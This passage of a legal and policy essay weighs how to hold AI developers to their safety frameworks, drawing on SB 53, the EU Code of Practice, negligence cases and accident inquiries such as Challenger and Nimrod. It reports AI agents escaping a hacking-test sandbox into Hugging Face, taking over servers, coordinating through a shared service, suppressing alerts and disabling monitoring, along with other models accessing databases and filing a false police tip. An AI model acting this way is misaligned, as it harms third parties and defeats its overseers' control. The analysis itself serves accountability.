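The words "in detail" could matter in New York, because a company that kept to a vague framework might still break the law. The new office can also consider requiring more reporting, including information after an incident, without going back to the legislature. New York seems to be preparing to enforce the law, since its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

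### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. For a model at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, took this to mean that the High rating alone made the safeguards necessary, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

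OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests suggested that the model lacked this ability, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

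The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording, because the rule specifies a capability level and a type of deployment, but not autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do serious damage on its own. But that is a reason to write the condition into the framework, which OpenAI could have done before the release. Under SB 53, it would have had to publish the change with a justification, which is not a heavy burden. If the "clarification" was a material change, OpenAI should have published a revised framework as well as a paragraph in a safety report.

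Even if OpenAI's reading were right, it would have another difficulty, because it conceded that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not show that the model lacked such autonomy, especially as an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI resolved the doubt about this second condition in its own favor, but it was more cautious about the first, the cyber rating. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold but treated it as High anyway.

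OpenAI could also argue that its own use of the model was not large enough to count as "large-scale internal deployment". An outsider would need usage figures to judge that.

The complaint seems to have ended without a public ruling. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 was written for this sort of charge, but the front page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the case may still involve SB 53.

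Courts typically read unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it. Applying this approach to safety frameworks would give companies a reason to fix vague rules early, because vagueness would no longer protect them. It would also make their lawyers more careful about promising anything. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little. The law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as the company is honest about the plan and follows it.

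### Sending in a reviewer

An outside reviewer might have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute in a few days. Internal documents from before the release would probably show whether staff had understood autonomy to be a condition all along, but The Midas Project could see only what OpenAI had published.

Homewood and colleagues discuss the practical choices a company would face in commissioning such a review: who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how to assess compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect decisions about models, and when to hold it. For each choice, they describe minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. They expect reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company.

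Homewood and colleagues also acknowledge that reviews have several drawbacks. A reviewer with access to sensitive information could leak it or be hacked. Reviews take money and staff time, and a bad result could damage the company's reputation. They think that practices from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them. It is odd to count the risk to reputation as a drawback, since a review that could never embarrass a company would give it little reason to comply. But that risk does explain why a company might choose the minimal version, or a friendly reviewer, if it were allowed to.

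From 2028, Illinois's audits will take away part of that choice. California and New York have no equivalent, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* points out, so the authorities there may have to ask for records after something has gone wrong, from a company that expects to be sued. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the public had heard about only a small fraction of these cases, and an annual review would have had a fair chance of finding more.

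### Do companies promise less when promises are binding?

The main objection to this view is that it puts the companies that promise most at a disadvantage. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken its framework, while a competitor that promises three and runs all three has a clean record. A company's lawyers would therefore have a reason to cut promises from its framework.

American courts have worried about the same thing for more than a century. In negligence cases, many courts let an injured person show the jury that the defendant broke its own safety manual, but they do not treat the breach as proof of negligence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required,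 but could also decide that the rules required more than due care.

Other courts have been more hesitant. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let a streetcar company's rules set the standard of care it owed. It reasoned that a cautious company may ask more of its staff than the law does, and that if courts used those rules against it, the company would be better off having none. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It held that a company's rules may go beyond ordinary care, and that the test is what a reasonable person would do, not what the company thinks ordinary care requires.

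The Minnesota court's worry applies less well to safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large AI developers to have a framework, so they can't discard it the way the streetcar company could have discarded its rulebook. AI companies also publish their frameworks partly so that people will trust them, whereas the streetcar company's instructions to its drivers were not a public promise. The worry about weaker rules remains, because the law lets each company decide how strict its framework is.

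SB 53 may also have changed the effect of a breach in a negligence case. It leaves other legal remedies intact, and under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of injury it was meant to prevent to a person it was meant to protect. An injured person could argue that the presumption applies because breaking a framework now violates a statute. A company would answer that the legislature let only the Attorney General enforce the law and meant it mainly to create transparency. If courts accepted the injured person's argument, breaking a promise in a framework could cost a company much more than a $1 million penalty, and companies would have more reason to promise less.

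The frameworks give the objection some support. Anthropic dropped its promise on absolute risk less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI left its instruction to halt development out of the document it wrote for regulators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED.

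But the timing does not fit the objection very well. OpenAI added its competitor clause and stopped promising independent audits in April 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and its policy is separate from its legal compliance documents, so it could have left the promise in place if enforcement had been its only worry. Competition and the difficulty of keeping the promises explain these changes at least as well as the law does. The law also seems to have made one framework broader in one respect. OpenAI's legal document uses SB 53's figure of 50 deaths, so it covers much smaller disasters than the company's voluntary framework does.

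A more likely effect of the law is that companies will make two sets of promises, a cautious one for the regulator and a more ambitious one for everybody else. The ban on misleading statements limits this, because it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. It would not apply to a company that made a promise sincerely and later changed its mind.

### Setting a minimum

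Supporters of enforcement can reply that legislators should decide what a company must promise in its framework, because a company cannot delete a promise that the law requires. SB 53 does part of this by listing the topics a framework must cover, and a legislature could add specific duties under each, such as naming the person who can stop a dangerous test.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of new models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors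 but might still be necessary. The effect on smaller competitors is limited for now, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a framework.

Adding a legal minimum makes this view less simple, and simplicity is part of its appeal. To decide how good a safeguard must be, legislators have to judge what is adequate, and holding companies to their own words was supposed to avoid that argument. Minimum procedures are easier to write because a legislature can require them without knowing how dangerous a model is. For example, it could require that somebody has the authority to stop a test, that staff record why they restarted one, or that an outsider reads the records once a year. Rules like these would have applied directly to OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026.

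Researchers could test whether enforcement weakens promises. They would take every version of every company's framework from 2023 onwards, hide the dates and company names, and have several readers count the firm commitments and rate how demanding each one is. Then they would compare how the ratings changed for companies covered by SB 53 and for companies too small to be covered. Because big and small developers differ in many other ways, the researchers should also compare different promises within the same company. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not, for example, a chatbot that flatters its users. If a company's promises about catastrophic risk weakened after the governor signed the law in September 2025 but its other safety promises did not, enforcement would be the likely cause. If both weakened together, competition would be a better explanation.

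The researchers would also need to find out how often companies kept their promises. A company that makes ten promises and keeps four may protect people less than one that makes six and keeps them all, and only inspecting internal records can show which of these outcomes the law has produced. Illinois's audits could supply some of that evidence from 2028, if the state publishes enough of the auditors' findings.

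## The view that the framework itself must be judged

A company can easily comply with a safety framework that requires little of it. If only compliance counts, a developer whose framework allowed hacking tests on a poorly isolated network would not be accountable when its agents escaped. Critics of that view want courts and regulators to ask whether the framework was adequate, too. The EU has written this question into its Code of Practice, American judges have asked a version of it for about a century, and California in effect put it to OpenAI in November 2026.

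### Why a company's own rules may not be enough

The main argument is that a company may not bear all the losses its safeguards would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected damage, of which the company itself would suffer $5 million through lawsuits and lost customers. A company that considers only its own finances will leave the safeguard out of its framework. It can then follow the framework perfectly while other people bear the remaining $25 million of expected damage.

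A customer who dislikes a developer's framework can buy from someone else, but third parties can be affected without ever having agreed to it. Hugging Face, for example, took no part in the test that sent OpenAI's agents to its servers. The California Attorney General argues that people who rely on internet-connected systems should not have to pay to protect themselves from "AI companies' unsafe experiments".

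Compensation after an incident may not solve this either. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI developers, cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. If nobody could pay for the damage, the safeguards have to be good enough before an incident happens.

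Competition is another reason to judge the framework itself. Anthropic, a leading developer, recommends safeguards for the whole industry that it does not commit to adopting alone. It has therefore published a standard of adequacy that its own binding rules do not guarantee it will meet. An investigator who looked only at compliance would have to ignore that standard.

### The two assessments in the EU Code

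The Code of Practice separates compliance from adequacy more clearly than any American law. Measure 1.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to periodically carry out a "Framework assessment" with two parts.

In the first part, on adequacy, the company assesses whether the processes and measures in its framework are appropriate for the systemic risks from its models, which are roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. It has to consider how it develops, sells and uses its models now, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months. A company that planned to train large teams of persistent agents would therefore have to ask whether its framework would be adequate for them before it had any. This assessment is meant to catch cases that no rule covers, which a compliance check would miss.

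The second part covers adherence, or compliance. The company lists each time since the last assessment that it did not follow its framework, with the reasons, and any measures it needs to take to keep following it. If the past lapses or the needed measures suggest a risk of future lapses, the company must write a plan to address that risk.

A company must do all this at least every 12 months, counted from when it places a model on the market. It must do it sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the adequacy of its framework, or its adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

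- The company is going to change how it develops models, in a way that could foreseeably make the risk from one of them unacceptable.
- Serious incidents or near misses have occurred that probably indicate an unacceptable risk. They may involve the company's own models or similar ones.
- The risk from a model has changed or is likely to change materially, for example because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained new abilities.

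The second example fills a gap, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly commits in its own documents to reviewing its framework after a harm. Both companies signed the Code, which requires them to assess their frameworks before the 12 months are up if an incident is telling enough. The words "similar models" extend this requirement to incidents involving other companies' models, so the break-in at Hugging Face probably gave Anthropic and Google grounds to reassess their frameworks too.

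After an assessment, a signatory has to update its framework "without undue delay" where appropriate and make sure that it is "at least state-of-the-art". A framework that met this standard in 2025 could fall short in 2026, even if unchanged, because other developers had found a better way to contain or monitor their models. The standard is also stricter than matching what most companies do, since the state of the art normally means the best available. A company may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

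The weakness of Measure 1.3 is that companies carry out the assessments themselves. They decide whether an incident reveals enough to count, and they define the levels of risk against which they measure adequacy. They must justify those levels, build in a safety margin, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework and every update within five business days. But the duty to share the framework does not cover the assessment, so if a company concluded that its framework was adequate and changed nothing, the AI Office might have to ask for the reasoning.

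### Whom the Code binds

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Most of the signatories are small firms that the safety chapter will not affect. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide would be subject to the duties it covers.

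The Commission enforces the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Following the Code is one accepted way to show compliance with the Act. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking it, but a company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

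It is less certain whether any of this applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The Code broadly requires signatories to take into account the models they are "developing" and "using" as well as those they sell, and they promise to go ahead with development or use only if the risk is acceptable. But the full risk assessment is due before a model goes on the market, and the 12-month period starts when it does. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. A model that never goes on sale in Europe therefore most likely falls outside the Commission's powers, even if the signatory has made promises about it.

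The July break-in shows how much this could matter. Only one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale. If it was on sale in Europe, the incident gave OpenAI a reason to reassess its whole framework. If Sol had not been involved, the Commission would have had a much weaker basis for asking about the internal research model, which did most of the damage.

### Custom and statute in negligence law

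In negligence law, the standard is the care that a reasonable person would have taken, and a company's own rules are only evidence of that standard. Defendants regularly argue that they did what everyone in the trade did, or that they obeyed the law.

The best-known ruling on whether following industry practice is enough is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and the court found that a prudent captain who heard them would have taken shelter. Neither tug had a working receiver. Their owners had not supplied any, and few other owners did at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a reliable set cost little and could save a ship. He wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a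 new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Industry custom still matters, though the court makes the final decision. A company that does less than its competitors will have trouble explaining why, and one that does the same can argue that the precaution it left out was untested or impractical.

Courts usually treat compliance with a statute in the same way, because legislators tend to set minimum requirements and cannot foresee every danger. One exception is *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which a child fell seriously ill after taking aspirin whose label warned of the risk only in English. The child's mother read only Spanish. The California Supreme Court refused to require a Spanish warning. The rules on drug labels required only English, and the court thought that legislators and regulators were better placed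 to decide which languages to add.

*Ramirez* would be weak support for an AI company arguing that SB 53 shows how California wants to handle catastrophic risk. The drug rules in that case specified what the label had to contain. SB 53 keeps other legal remedies available and leaves the level of safety to each company, so a court that deferred to it would be deferring to the company's own framework.

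### Weighing the cost of a pause

Fifteen years after the tugboat case, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested a way to decide which precautions a reasonable person would take. A barge with nobody on board had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk. Under Hand's test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Because a precaution rarely removes a risk completely, it is more useful to compare B with how much the precaution would reduce the expected loss.

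Here is how that might work for pausing an evaluation, with invented numbers. A company is running a hacking test, and pausing it costs $200,000 a day in idle computers and delayed work. If the agents escape and break into another business, they will cause $20 million in damage. During a pause, engineers can look for holes in the sandbox.

| Situation | Chance of a break-in without and with the pause | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the pause | Negligent not to pause? |
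|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs; two-day pause | 1%, falling to 0.5% | $100,000 | $400,000 | No |
| Agents have taken over an internal server; two-day pause | 5%, falling to 1% | $800,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Same warning; 30-day pause | 5%, falling to 0.5% | $900,000 | $6 million | No |

A company that keeps testing acts reasonably in the first row, even if its agents then escape, but negligently in the second, because the warning sign has raised the probability of an escape. The test does not require every possible precaution. In the third row, the extra 28 days cost $5.6 million and avoid only another $100,000 of expected loss.

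Monitoring may be more cost-effective than stopping. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so monitoring a test that uses $1 million of computing would cost about $200,000. If monitoring cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 2%, it would avoid $600,000 of expected loss.

The arithmetic so far leaves out catastrophes. Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance that the agents cause $50 billion of damage, say by disabling power grids, and that a two-day pause would halve that chance. The pause would then prevent $2.5 million of expected damage, which is enough by itself that the company should have paused even without a warning. If the chance is one in a million, the same pause prevents only $25,000 of expected damage. Nobody currently knows which probability is closer to the truth. The test is therefore most useful where ordinary losses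 already justify a precaution, and least useful for the disasters that safety frameworks mainly address.

Judges and juries seldom do this calculation with real figures, but it is a good description of what they have to weigh. It also includes the full losses to strangers, which a company writing its own framework has less reason to count.

### California's case against OpenAI

California filed its lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which lets officials act against conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. The suit does not include a negligence claim.

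California announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state now alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, in a flawed environment that the models could exploit. It points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it describes the break-in as one of many incidents, citing the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office.

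The opening of the complaint does not define a loss of control, so the 80 cases could range from an agent that used a forbidden website to one that took over a server. It describes some of the serious ones, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health databases and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

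At least one allegation conflicts with OpenAI's account. California writes that OpenAI, by its own telling, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's chronology, its own investigators made the connection on July 20. The court may have to decide which is right, because the answer bears on how well OpenAI's monitoring was working.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the nuisance, pay civil penalties and, according to Boone, give up profits from the practices in question. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the state was seeking damages, but the complaint's title mentions only penalties and orders of this kind. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go up to $2,500 per violation. At one violation per incident, 80 incidents would bring at most $200,000,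 a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can count each deceptive message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court did so when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards could therefore cost it far more than the claim that the safeguards were poor.

The lawsuit largely does not rely on SB 53. The state could still use that law in its unfair competition claim, but the nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI having broken a promise, or even having published a framework.

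In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and a year later he signed the narrower SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thought it was a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. In his nuisance claim, Bonta is asking a judge to apply something close to the standard that Newsom rejected. OpenAI could argue that this is a matter for the legislature. Under California law, conduct that a statute expressly authorises is not a nuisance, but SB 53 does not authorise running a hacking test in an insecure sandbox.

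The nuisance claim is also difficult because a public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, and the known victims of the July break-in were a few companies. California relies mainly on the danger to everyone else who uses a computer network. Courts have also disagreed about how broadly this old doctrine applies. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The paint case helps California most where the state can prove what OpenAI knew.

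Other states have gone further by demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it could show that the testing was safe. This would reverse the burden of proof by requiring OpenAI to show that its safeguards were adequate before anyone had shown that they were not. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter, in which 15 states, including Texas and Florida, also told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who report wrongdoing.

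Most of the other state lawsuits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT. Eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida's suit from June does include a negligence claim (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). It could produce an earlier ruling on what reasonable care means for an AI developer, though the ruling would concern a consumer product rather than tests inside a laboratory.

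### OpenAI's reply that every lab has the problem

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also cited its work since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

There is evidence that OpenAI is not alone. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs begin their complaint with four incidents taken from press reports, two involving OpenAI's models and two involving Anthropic's. OpenAI's models tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library in one incident and got into an Australian government health database in another. One Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia. The nonprofits also sued Google, Meta and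 SpaceX, but none of the four incidents involved those companies.

Even if every lab has had such incidents, that is not much of a defence under the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. The rule comes from negligence law, but a court deciding whether OpenAI unreasonably endangered the public would probably reason similarly. The reply also shows that OpenAI and its competitors knew about the danger. A known danger calls for more care, as the second row of the table shows.

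OpenAI would do better to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If so, there was little human oversight of such tests across the industry, and OpenAI was not unusually careless in that respect.

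But this argument may also count against OpenAI, because it did not run its reasoning monitors on the tests that led to the break-in. If AI monitoring was customary in the industry, OpenAI may have fallen short of that custom. The monitors also resemble Hand's radio sets, because OpenAI already used them elsewhere, could afford them, and estimates that the version it had by August would have raised the alarm in time.

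The Anthropic incidents are also much less serious than what happened at Hugging Face. A false tip can waste police time or put an innocent person under suspicion, but that is far less serious than hundreds of agents working together for days to break into another company's servers. The Anthropic incidents show that other labs' agents also misbehave, but not that other labs would have restarted a hacking test two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. To determine that, a court would need to see how Anthropic, Google and others contained similar tests in the first half of 2026, and it could order them to provide the records.

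The complaint about being singled out does not make OpenAI's own conduct any more reasonable, but it has more force as an argument about remedies. If a judge required expensive controls at OpenAI alone, its competitors could gain an advantage by keeping weaker ones. That would be a reason to impose the same rules on everyone, and perhaps to sue more than one company. California may yet sue others. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic too, according to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*.

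### Can anyone apply a standard that does not exist?

A more general objection is that there is no agreed standard for how safe an AI model must be, so a court would have to invent one, choosing between experts who disagree, and apply it to decisions a company has already made. Developers would learn what the law required only after they had broken it.

Medical malpractice law is a precedent for deferring to practitioners. American courts have usually let the profession's customary practice define reasonable care, because jurors are poorly placed to second-guess doctors. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it could have saved her sight.

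AI developers have a weaker claim to such deference than doctors. Medical custom draws on long experience with patients, and licensing bodies can discipline bad doctors. The customs for containing AI agents are a few years old at most, and the companies that set them are competing to release models quickly.

The objection holds for some questions, such as whether a company has put its threshold for biological weapons in the right place. A judge has no good way to decide that, because the answer depends on tiny probabilities and enormous losses. But no one needed an agreed level of safety at sea to see that a tug should carry a radio. A judge can likewise decide whether a company should have switched on a monitor it already owned, or found out why agents had taken over a server before it restarted them.

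A specialist regulator has advantages over a court on the harder questions, because it can compare several companies' frameworks and ask for changes before anyone is hurt. But it needs enough experts to do this. When the EU published its Code in 2025, the people who had led the drafting of the safety chapter warned that the AI Office had too few. They called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act.

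A mistake about adequacy could also make people less safe. The 15 states want OpenAI to stop a type of test until it can show that the test is safe. But companies use such tests to find out what their models can do, and a framework built on capability thresholds does not work without them. A judge who considered only the danger of another escape would overlook the risk of releasing a model whose hacking abilities nobody had measured. An order to run the tests with better containment, continuous monitoring and a named person who can stop them would avoid most of that risk.

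## The view that finding causes should come before assigning fault

Many safety scientists and accident investigators object to both of the previous views because both put reaching a verdict first. On June 27, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that a hacking test could continue, although they knew its agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. Someone checking compliance would ask whether a rule required the staff to stop the test, but the answer would not explain why continuing seemed sensible to people who knew about the messages. Unless someone finds out why, the next team may well give the same advice.

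The prospect of punishment also gives people a reason not to tell investigators about their mistakes. Near misses are the easiest to hide because nobody was hurt. On this view, a company or regulator should find the causes first and consider fault afterwards, preferably through a different body.

### Rules, practice and paperwork

The safety scientist Sidney Dekker, in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), compares two models of how procedures produce safety. In the first, a procedure is the best way to do a job, so safety comes from following it, and managers improve safety by insisting that people do so. In the second, a procedure is a resource that takes skill to apply, because its author could not foresee every situation, and managers improve safety by studying why practice differs from the procedure.

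Dekker prefers the second model, partly because under the first, an investigator who knows the outcome can criticise workers either for following a procedure that did not fit the situation or for departing from it in the wrong way. Dekker discusses the crew of Swissair Flight 111, who were working through checklists for smoke in 1998 when fire overwhelmed the aircraft. Canadian investigators concluded that the crew would not have survived even if they had done what seems obvious in hindsight, which was to drop the checklists and dive for the nearest airport.

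In the second model, a broken rule still matters as a clue to the cause. If testers at an AI company skip a required step, the investigator asks whether they were short of time, lacked the tools or thought the step was pointless, since each needs a different remedy.

Chris Argyris, an organisational theorist at Harvard, described a related distinction in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977). A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns on the heating when a room gets colder than that, which Argyris called single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, somebody also asks whether 68 is the right setting. OpenAI corrected a fault when it rebuilt its compromised server in July, and later changed the rules behind that fault when it decided to define who may restart a paused test.

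Argyris found that organisations are bad at the second kind of learning because it means telling senior people that their policies are wrong. At one large corporation, at least five people knew that a product was failing six years before top management dropped it. By then, losses had passed $100 million. Managers in between had softened the bad news before passing it on. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders handling the response. The staff who knew may have been afraid to raise it, or may have thought it unimportant.

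Double-loop learning, which means questioning a rule as well as the failure to follow it, does not guarantee a better rule. When Anthropic rewrote requirements it had missed in 2024, its response had the form of double-loop learning, whether or not it made anyone safer.

Drew Rae and David Provan, in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), distinguish activities done in the name of safety from the actual safety of an operation. They call these activities safety work, which includes meetings, audits, rules, risk assessments and physical changes to the workplace. Organisations do much of this work to reassure themselves or satisfy outsiders, so it can continue for years whether or not it prevents accidents. A risk report is safety work, and a review of whether it came out on time assesses that work. The safety of the operation depends on things like whether a test environment can contain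 the agents inside it.

Rae and Provan claim only that the effect of safety work has to be shown, not that the work is useless. The same applies to accident investigations, because a 91-page report would be safety work even if it changed nothing in the laboratory.

### Challenger: accepting damage one flight at a time

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The night before, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had recommended against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the recommendation.

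After years of work on the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules. She had expected to find misconduct, and many people had concluded that NASA broke its rules to keep to its schedule. Since 1981, engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals after flights. They analysed the damage, judged that enough margin remained, and took that judgement through the formal review before the next launch. Each acceptance made similar damage look normal the next time, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Even on the night before the launch, the managers were applying NASA's usual standard of proof, which the engineers' limited data on cold weather did not meet.

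The procedure missed the trend across flights. The presidential commission on the accident judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan later did. It criticised them for repeatedly waiving launch constraints (formal holds placed on later flights because of a known problem) and for not telling the most senior officials about the engineers' objections. It recommended that NASA record the main review meetings and set a policy on who could impose and remove launch constraints. NASA redesigned the joint and set up a safety office that reported directly to its administrator.

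These changes did not end the habit. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and the investigating board found that NASA had again come to treat the damage as normal.

### Nimrod: a safety case as paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

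The Ministry of Defence required a safety case for the aircraft. BAE Systems prepared it, the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and the ministry's project team accepted it. But Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

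The safety case missed the danger that fuel could leak onto a very hot pipe, the probable cause of the fire. It listed the relevant hazard but rated the risk "improbable". A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this near miss should have been a warning.

In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and fly the aircraft. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by the people who run the system.

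Nimrod fits this view less well than Challenger, because carrying out a required analysis badly barely counts as compliance. Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people by name. His review is one of the most respected studies of how safety paperwork fails, so an inquiry can evidently both look for deep causes and assign blame. However, the review had the aircraft's full records and did not depend on people volunteering reports of near misses.

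### The 737 MAX: certifying the parts

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review with NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and the review issued its report in October 2019.

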